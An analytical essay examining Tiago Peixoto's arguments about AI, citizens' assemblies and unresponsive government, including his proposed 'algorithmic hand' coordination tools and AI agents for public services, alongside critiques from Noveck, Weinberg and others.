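Peixoto attributes the stalemate to representative institutions responding to wealthy interests rather than popular majorities. He draws on work by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, among others. In *AI and the Future of Government*, Peixoto, Canuto and Jordan (2024) summarise a 2005 study in which Gilens found that when Americans at different income levels want different policies, the government overwhelmingly follows the wealthiest. They list a 2014 study by Gilens and Page among those that found similar patterns.

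This research does not fit background checks very well, because it is most informative about questions on which rich and poor disagree, and Peixoto gives no evidence that they disagree on this issue. A well-organised minority, or the many stages at which an American bill can fail, might explain the stalemate at least as well. Whichever explanation is right, more deliberation would not remove the obstacle. But the remedies would differ, since limits on political donations would do little about a Senate voting rule.

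The same imbalance of power affects who pays for deliberation. Peixoto argues that deliberation has stayed small because those most able to fund it at scale have the least interest in what it might recommend. Companies spend billions a year on lobbying, marketing and public relations, but Peixoto finds it hard to imagine them paying for an assembly on drug prices or banking regulation, though they might happily sponsor one on "innovation policy". Citizens could end up deliberating about bike lanes while companies and officials settle public transport contracts in private. Peixoto would rather have a few assemblies that confront inequalities of power than many that avoid them.

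The incentive is plausible, but Peixoto does not count how many assemblies have tackled threatening subjects or who funded them. The argument also depends on the claim that cost is not the main obstacle, but Spada and Peixoto call a system of linked assemblies very costly and say that around 1,000 participants would normally require hundreds of moderators. If AI removed most of that expense, advocates would depend less on rich funders, which would weaken this part of Peixoto's case. Advocates would still need a government willing to act on the results.

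### Could AI make governments less responsive?

In their 2024 policy paper, Peixoto and colleagues suggest that AI may do more harm to democracy through the economy than through deepfakes or misinformation. Rich and poor people often want the same policies, so ordinary citizens get much of what they want even from a government that favours the rich. If AI widens inequality, Peixoto and colleagues expect rich and poor to disagree more, particularly on taxes and social protection. Richer people may also switch to private services, leaving fewer influential users to complain when public services get worse.

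This forecast depends on three uncertain steps, which are AI increasing inequality, inequality making people's preferences diverge, and governments continuing to favour the rich. The paper cites research on all three, but if any of them turned out differently, the predicted loss of responsiveness might not follow.

Peixoto and colleagues think it unlikely that governments will use AI to improve services and so offset some of the damage, because companies adopt AI faster and governments have a poor record with digital projects. They cite the World Bank's 2016 *World Development Report*, which reported that fewer than 20 percent of digital government projects fully achieved their objectives. A review of 15 European government AI projects found that success depended largely on what the institutions could already do. The 20 percent figure covers only full successes, and a project that achieves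 half its aims may still be worthwhile. Most of this record also concerns older technology, so it supports caution more than a prediction that current AI will fail.

Peixoto also worries about software that poses as citizens. In a 2023 post on Democracy Spot, Peixoto described an experiment in which researchers sent more than 7,000 American state legislators emails written either by people or by GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. The response rates differed by only 2 percent, and on some topics not at all. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so legislators presumably find it even harder to tell AI-written emails from human ones. The OECD now lists AI-generated contributions meant to alter the result of a consultation among the abuses that moderation software should prevent.

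The experiment shows that fake constituents got replies to their emails, but not that they changed policy or got anything else they asked for. More seriously, chatbots may undermine Peixoto's own hope that large numbers will be hard to ignore. If one person with a chatbot could have written 10,000 comments, an official has a respectable excuse for ignoring all of them. In Peixoto's gloomiest scenario, governments use bots to reply, leaving people out of the conversation altogether.

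Spada and Peixoto argue that choosing participants by lottery makes it harder for pressure groups to capture a public consultation, and that lotteries would remain useful even if technology allowed millions to deliberate. They recall an online event at which Barack Obama's White House invited questions from the public. About 92,000 people posted questions, and seven of the ten most popular ones on the budget were about legalising marijuana, reportedly because of a campaign by a pressure group. A lottery that invites identifiable people should also make it harder for bots to get in. But a lottery also keeps most people out, which sacrifices part of the inclusiveness that scale was supposed to bring.

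### Noveck's case for AI that helps governments listen

Beth Simone Noveck, a Northeastern University professor who was New Jersey's first chief AI strategist, is more optimistic than Peixoto. In *Democracy has a listening problem. These AI tools could actually help*, an article adapted from her book *Reboot: AI and the Race to Save Democracy* (June 2026, according to Kirkus Reviews), she argues that earlier web platforms only increased the volume of talk. She thinks AI may finally let institutions organise what the public tells them and act on it.

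In *Why the Future of Democracy May Depend on AI*, Noveck recalls inviting Americans to suggest policies during the 2008 presidential transition. More than 125,000 people sent in 44,000 ideas, and the organisers had no way to make sense of them. When Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents about the city's future, nearly 8,000 people contributed almost 4,000 ideas and more than a million responses to them. This time AI tools grouped the ideas and identified points of agreement, and Noveck reports that the results are shaping the city's 25-year plan.

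This is a good answer to a shortage of capacity. Even a president who wanted to use those 44,000 ideas would have had to find the good ones first. Noveck also agrees with Peixoto more than the book's subtitle might suggest. She criticises evaluations that count participants instead of measuring effects on policy, and says participation becomes meaningful only when it is connected to decisions.

It is less clear that AI makes an unwilling government listen. One of Noveck's best examples is Joca, a golden retriever that died in Brazil after an airline's mistake. A young man named Fernando drafted a proposal on animal transport through the Senate's online portal, other citizens signed it, senators held a hearing, and the proposal became the basis for a law. The Senate now uses AI to match bills with ideas that residents have already submitted, which may well be useful. But in Noveck's account,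 Joca's case became law because of public outrage and a portal that connected citizens to senators, not because of AI.

Greater capacity might still affect willingness indirectly. Once software can summarise every submission, officials can no longer say they had no time to read them, so ignoring them becomes more obvious. That hurts an official only if journalists, opponents or voters make an issue of it. Noveck's argument would then depend on the same outside pressure as Peixoto's.

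In *Can AI save democracy?*, a review of *Reboot*, Alpert (2026) objects that Noveck treats a crisis of trust as a shortage of institutional capacity. Alpert argues that legitimacy comes from citizens feeling that they took part in a decision, so an algorithm that designs a better bus route does not provide it. Peixoto's complaint is different, since people can feel included by a government that then does nothing they asked for. Alpert's objection is also a little unfair to Noveck, who, according to Kirkus Reviews, says that AI needs political will and public engagement to serve democratic goals.

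In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in May, Weinberg (2026) takes a position between Noveck's and Peixoto's. Weinberg says the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and the constraints are "political and bureaucratic", but most of the proposed remedies add capacity, including staff who understand AI, independent audits, technical standards and open-source software. Governments do need this capacity. In one of Weinberg's hypothetical cases, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan warn about its effect on an immigrant neighbourhood, and an AI summary merges them into a vague category or omits them. Officials without the skills to check the summary might never notice.

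None of this gives officials a reason to follow a summary they know is accurate. Weinberg's proposal for tracking decisions comes closer, because organisers and independent auditors would use AI to compare citizens' recommendations with what the government later did, and publish the results. A mayor could still ignore the recommendations, but campaigners and rival candidates would have a specific record to use against the mayor.

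## Do Peixoto's own AI proposals escape the critique?

Despite his doubts about AI, Peixoto thinks it would be a mistake for governments to leave it alone for now. *Unwritten 2025* begins with an official who complained that whenever colleagues discussed "AI readiness", someone told them to wait or to do something else first. Peixoto sides with the official. He calls the familiar remark that nobody knows where the technology is going a "comfortable excuse" that helps those who benefit from the status quo.

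Peixoto and colleagues began trying out mobile phones and voice recognition in participatory processes more than twenty years ago, without knowing what would become of either. Peixoto also contrasts Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that mined personal data, with Estonia, where citizens vote from home using secure digital IDs, and attributes the difference to purpose and values. But the post that draws this contrast rejects solutionism and ridicules a pitch to democratise healthcare with an "empathy-enhanced chatbot".

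The post does not explain how delay favours the powerful. An article that Peixoto wrote with the technologist Luke Jordan suggests one way: richer people buy private AI tools while everyone else waits for the government to act. This is plausible, but haste can also hurt the poor, since the people who depend most on public services lose most when a new system fails. And Estonia had a government that wanted its system to work, which Peixoto's research finds is missing elsewhere.

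### From agreement to pressure

The algorithmic hand is Peixoto's most ambitious attempt to use AI without relapsing into solutionism. The name plays on the invisible hand of the market, which adds up individual self-interest, and the visible hand of the state, which gives orders. As Peixoto describes it, the process has four steps:

1. Large numbers of people deliberate and agree on a demand.
2. AI finds the moment and the officials where pressure is most likely to work.
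3. People act together at that moment.
4. Officials find it costly to ignore them.

Most civic tech makes it easier for people to speak but does not ensure that anyone will listen. The algorithmic hand is supposed to make officials more willing to act by giving them a reason to do so. In that respect, the proposal answers the critique, provided that the last two steps would happen.

AI could also mobilise people who had not deliberated, around a goal chosen by an organisation or an algorithm. Peixoto thinks this would be hard to tell apart from manipulation, because citizens could not trace how the targets were picked. His model is Ella Baker, a civil rights organiser whose community meetings combined political discussion with planning. He contrasts these meetings with a randomly selected panel about segregation, which he thinks would have wasted Rosa Parks's time.

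Baker's meetings took place inside a movement, however, and an assembly chosen by lot has no movement behind it. Even an assembly of 10,000 Americans would have only about 23 members in each of the 435 House districts. Almost all the pressure would have to come from people who had not deliberated and might not care what the assembly concluded. Peixoto says the tools can give leverage to existing movements but cannot start new ones, so an assembly would still need a movement willing to take up its demand.

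### One campaign, three imagined tools

Suppose a large assembly on farm policy wants the government to move subsidies from crops that often go to waste to fresh food for poor neighbourhoods. Peixoto's "adaptive coalition architectures" would compare groups' priorities, voting records and media coverage to find potential allies that rarely work together. Peixoto's example is a temporary alliance on farm subsidies between food-justice advocates and anti-waste environmentalists. The system could also suggest a shared message and conditions for ending the alliance.

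A "focal-point generator" would then search legislative agendas, protest permits and weather data for the best time to act. In Peixoto's example, it finds a committee vote on an amendment and alerts the campaign that 5,000 more calls from constituents by Wednesday would raise the chance of passage from 32 to 47 percent. Peixoto invented these figures as an illustration.

Finally, a "contribution ledger" would record calls, donations and door-knocking so that participants could see others doing their share. For example, participants might get a message that 200 more calls by midnight would "unlock a field organizer". The ledger addresses free-riding, where people leave the work to others because they will benefit anyway.

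Peixoto's invented figures show why the campaign would need the ledger. If 5,000 calls add 15 percentage points, each call adds 0.003 points on average, or about one chance in 33,000 of changing the result. Few people would make a call for that alone, even if they fully trusted the prediction. They would need to feel part of a shared effort, which depends on seeing other people take part.

The prediction would also be very difficult. Campaigns probably make the most calls when a vote is close, so a system trained on past votes could easily confuse the effect of the calls with the closeness of the vote. Peixoto admits that the necessary data is scattered across jurisdictions, and that the companies able to build such systems have commercial rather than civic motives. The closest existing system in the paper is Parlex, which belongs to the British government and predicts how members of parliament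 will react to proposed policies.

A further problem is that legislators may take calls seriously partly because calling takes some effort. If software reduces that effort to a tap on a screen, 5,000 calls could count for much less than they do now. Easier coordination would then produce more calls but about the same amount of pressure on legislators.

### Opponents and lost skills

Peixoto acknowledges the proposal's main limits. None of the three tools exists at scale, and nobody has shown that they are feasible. Opponents could use the same systems to manipulate people or organise against a campaign, and Peixoto expects those with the most to lose to use them first and more effectively. In the farm example, the growers who receive the subsidies could generate 5,000 calls of their own.

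The tools might still help the public more than they help lobbyists. A trade association already pays people to watch committee calendars, so software that does this cheaply adds little, whereas a group of volunteers may have had no one doing it. I expect this difference to be largest for simple tasks, such as spotting an upcoming vote, and smallest for predictions that need expensive data.

Peixoto also worries that prompts will replace the learning that comes from organising. An app that tells people when and where to act might win a vote without leaving an organisation behind. The civil rights movement won changes in the law and also taught many people to build coalitions and recover from defeats. Peixoto therefore wants AI to point out opportunities and leave tactical decisions to organisers. An early example is Peter Levine's Civic Helpdesk, which drafts agendas and recruitment messages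 for grassroots groups.

A paper from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, offers a way to test this. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney et al., 2026) identifies seven skills that assemblies exercise: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. The test is whether people keep each skill once a tool is gone. An abacus strengthens arithmetic because people who learn on one can still calculate without it, while software that does the work for people may weaken the skill.

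AI can support a group's deliberation or take over part of it. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages. AI helped give each member a summary in their own language, which a facilitator reviewed, and the members then had a common text to discuss and revise. But when AI sorts a group's ideas into themes and presents the result as finished, facilitators report that the group loses energy, and one described the sorting as the heart of the process.

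There is still little evidence. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension reduced people's performance after they lost access to it. The experiment covered individual tasks, and Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they have to reason from principle about many deliberation tools because nobody has tested them.

By this standard, the coalition tool looks fairly safe, because the groups would still have to negotiate with each other. The timing tool is more worrying, because judging when to apply pressure is a large part of what organisers do. Leaving the final decision to them may not be enough. If the software is right more often than they are, a group that overrules it will lose votes, and most groups will probably learn to do what it recommends.

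### Who controls the system?

Peixoto uses a telephone service to show why control matters. In much of the rural American South in the early 1960s, long-distance calls went through operators. Telephone companies hired only white operators, many of whom monitored civil rights calls or refused to connect them. Wide Area Telephone Service (WATS) lines bypassed the operators and allowed unlimited calls within a region for a fixed monthly fee. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and other groups paid for shared lines, which activists used to report violence and coordinate their response.

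Organisers suspected that the FBI was listening to their telephone lines, and later investigations confirmed it. Peixoto argues that the lines remained invaluable because the movement decided who could use them, how to share information and which incidents to escalate. When the FBI tapped Martin Luther King Jr.'s calls, the telephone became a tool of control.

The example only partly supports Peixoto. The movement controlled how it used the lines, but it did not own the network and could not keep the FBI out. The lines were useful anyway, so perhaps a movement can tolerate more outside control than Peixoto suggests. But a contribution ledger would be much more dangerous than a telephone, because it would hold a lasting record of who had done what that a hostile government could seize.

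Peixoto proposes several safeguards. Peixoto distrusts control by companies, the state or philanthropists, and suggests that a cooperative, a board representing several groups or a public utility could govern the system instead. Its models should be open source, and its funders should be publicly known. Participation should be voluntary, and users should be able to override the system or abandon it. The ledger could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that might let a campaign prove, without revealing anyone's identity, that 5,000 different constituents had called.

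Peixoto cites two studies as encouragement. In one, Indian community groups chose the criteria for judging health chatbots, and their assessments differed markedly from those of automated tests. In the other, researchers trained an Anthropic model on principles from public deliberation, and it became less biased and performed as well as before. These studies suggest that the public can usefully shape an AI system when its developers cooperate. They offer little evidence on whether a movement could afford to run one or protect it from a determined opponent.

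### Agents for public services

In *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Peixoto and Luke Jordan argue that governments should promote AI agents, meaning software that fills in forms and deals with public offices on a person's behalf. The proposal is surprising from Jordan, whose guide *Don't Build It* advises people to "just say no" when someone suggests building technology. Peixoto praised the guide on Democracy Spot.

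Peixoto and Jordan start from the fact that people with money can already get through bureaucracy more easily. British applicants can pay extra for a faster passport, and middle-class Brazilians hire intermediaries called *despachantes* to handle the paperwork. If governments ban or ignore AI agents, Peixoto and Jordan expect companies to sell them anyway, in a legal grey zone where the software poses as the applicant. Development costs and legal risk would keep prices high, so only the rich could afford agents and everyone else would still have to queue.

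Their proposal has several parts, some of which change institutions more than others.

| Part | What it would do | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Agency | Promote fair uses of agents in public services | Creates a new body, with no stated power over other agencies |
| Power of attorney for agents | Let people authorise an approved agent to sign for them for listed services | The law on who can act for a citizen |
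| Approved competing agents | Pay companies a fixed public fee for each successful application | Who pays, and what companies have a reason to build |
| Public option | Offer a government agent from the start | Citizens' dependence on private companies |
| The agents themselves | Fill in and submit forms | Nothing beyond the paperwork |

The power of attorney and the public fee would change rules and incentives, so the proposal is more than a plan to build an app. Peixoto and Jordan recognise that companies may resist. They want a public option from the beginning because American tax-preparation firms spent years blocking a free government filing service, which launched only in 2024.

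Their model is open banking, in which authorised companies can manage a customer's accounts with permission. They admit that approval could become slow and leave citizens with a list of bad agents, while richer people used better ones that were not on the list. If approval were too easy, fraudsters could get people's digital signatures. And if companies received the same fixed fee for a licence renewal as for a disputed disability claim, they would concentrate on renewals.

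Most of these changes affect access to a service rather than the service itself. An agent can apply for social housing in seconds but cannot shorten the waiting list. The proposal also does not give officials a new reason to respond to the public, although it does not claim to.

In *AI in government from tools to transformation*, Lewis warns that AI may amplify government inefficiency unless structural reform accompanies it. A stricter view is that governments should repair broken services before adding agents. If a form is so complicated that people need software to complete it, the government should simplify the form. Agents could delay that repair, because the people best placed to complain would no longer notice the problem.

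Peixoto would presumably answer, as in *Unwritten 2025*, that doing something else first is another way of waiting. Some services have been bad for decades, and the people in the queue need help now. But Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, warn of "agentic flooding", in which agents make services so easy to request that demand surges, and governments' attempts to control it could make access less fair. Giving everyone an agent without reforming the office might then just move the queue from the front desk to the back office. That seems to me a good reason to reform the office while introducing agents, but not to delay them until the reform is complete.

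Peixoto also contributed to a much more optimistic paper, *The Agentic State*, in which Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) expect that "bureaucracy melts away" as agents take over routine decisions. They call technology "no panacea" without institutional reform, but they also want agents to work around broken procedures without waiting for anyone to standardise them. They ask what will happen if only some citizens can afford the best agents, but they do not cover AI's effects on politics or how to regulate AI in any depth. The paper comes closer to solutionism than any other work discussed here with Peixoto's name on it, although Luukas Ilves was the lead author and Peixoto may not agree with every line.

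### The objection from mass politics

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), writing in the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*, object to the whole effort to improve citizens' assemblies with AI. They think the main problems with assemblies are that they remove political conflict and treat citizens as isolated individuals, and that AI can add participants and cut costs without changing either. They also think it distracts reformers from the parties, trade unions and movements through which large numbers of people exercise power, and gives a few technology companies a role in running democracy.

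Oleart and Palomo Hernández's clearest target is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which they call "deliberation without citizens" because participants respond to the machine's drafts rather than to each other. They also observed a European citizens' panel on virtual worlds in 2023. The organisers gave members virtual-reality goggles for an online session, but the members talked almost entirely by ordinary videoconference. The panel's final recommendations were very friendly to business.

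Peixoto agrees with much of this, including that democratic gains come from collective action, that sponsors can steer assemblies towards harmless subjects, and that ownership determines whom AI serves. The algorithmic hand is partly meant to reconnect deliberation with organising, so it avoids the charge that AI is only there to help people talk.

Peixoto wants larger and more representative assemblies whose conclusions movements can use. Oleart and Palomo Hernández would instead stop aiming for a representative sample and connect deliberation directly to organised groups that already represent people in conflict with one another. They do see promise in some technology, such as worker-owned tools. In *Digital Democracy from Below*, an essay collection published in October 2026, Reia, Geuns and Bassoff likewise look for democratic control of technology in less obvious places, such as government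 procurement and user-written tests of AI.

Ownership is the harder problem for Peixoto. A cooperative that governs a coordination tool might still have to rent the tool's language model from a large company. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that price rises or political disputes could cut off access, and suggest using open or publicly developed models, which might perform worse at first. A movement would then have to choose between independence and the best predictions, while its opponents could buy access to the best models.

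Peixoto argues that refusing to test AI coordination means accepting unresponsive government as inevitable. That is too strong, since people can refuse and still organise without AI, as the civil rights movement did. Peixoto comes close to admitting this elsewhere in the paper, worrying that imagining AI tools may replace actual organising and conceding that people in this field, Peixoto included, find it easier to design a system than to build a movement. Peixoto's proposal depends on organised power, so it cannot be the main source of that power.

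Redistributing power usually takes power, which Peixoto calls the "bootstrap problem". The paper's most practical response has little to do with AI. It is to concentrate deliberation on the rules that decide who has influence, such as those on lobbying and elections, and to feed it into ballot initiatives, referendums and recall votes. A campaign could use AI to gather signatures and have a good chance of changing policy where citizens can already force a binding vote. Elsewhere, citizens would first have to win that right from the officials it would constrain.
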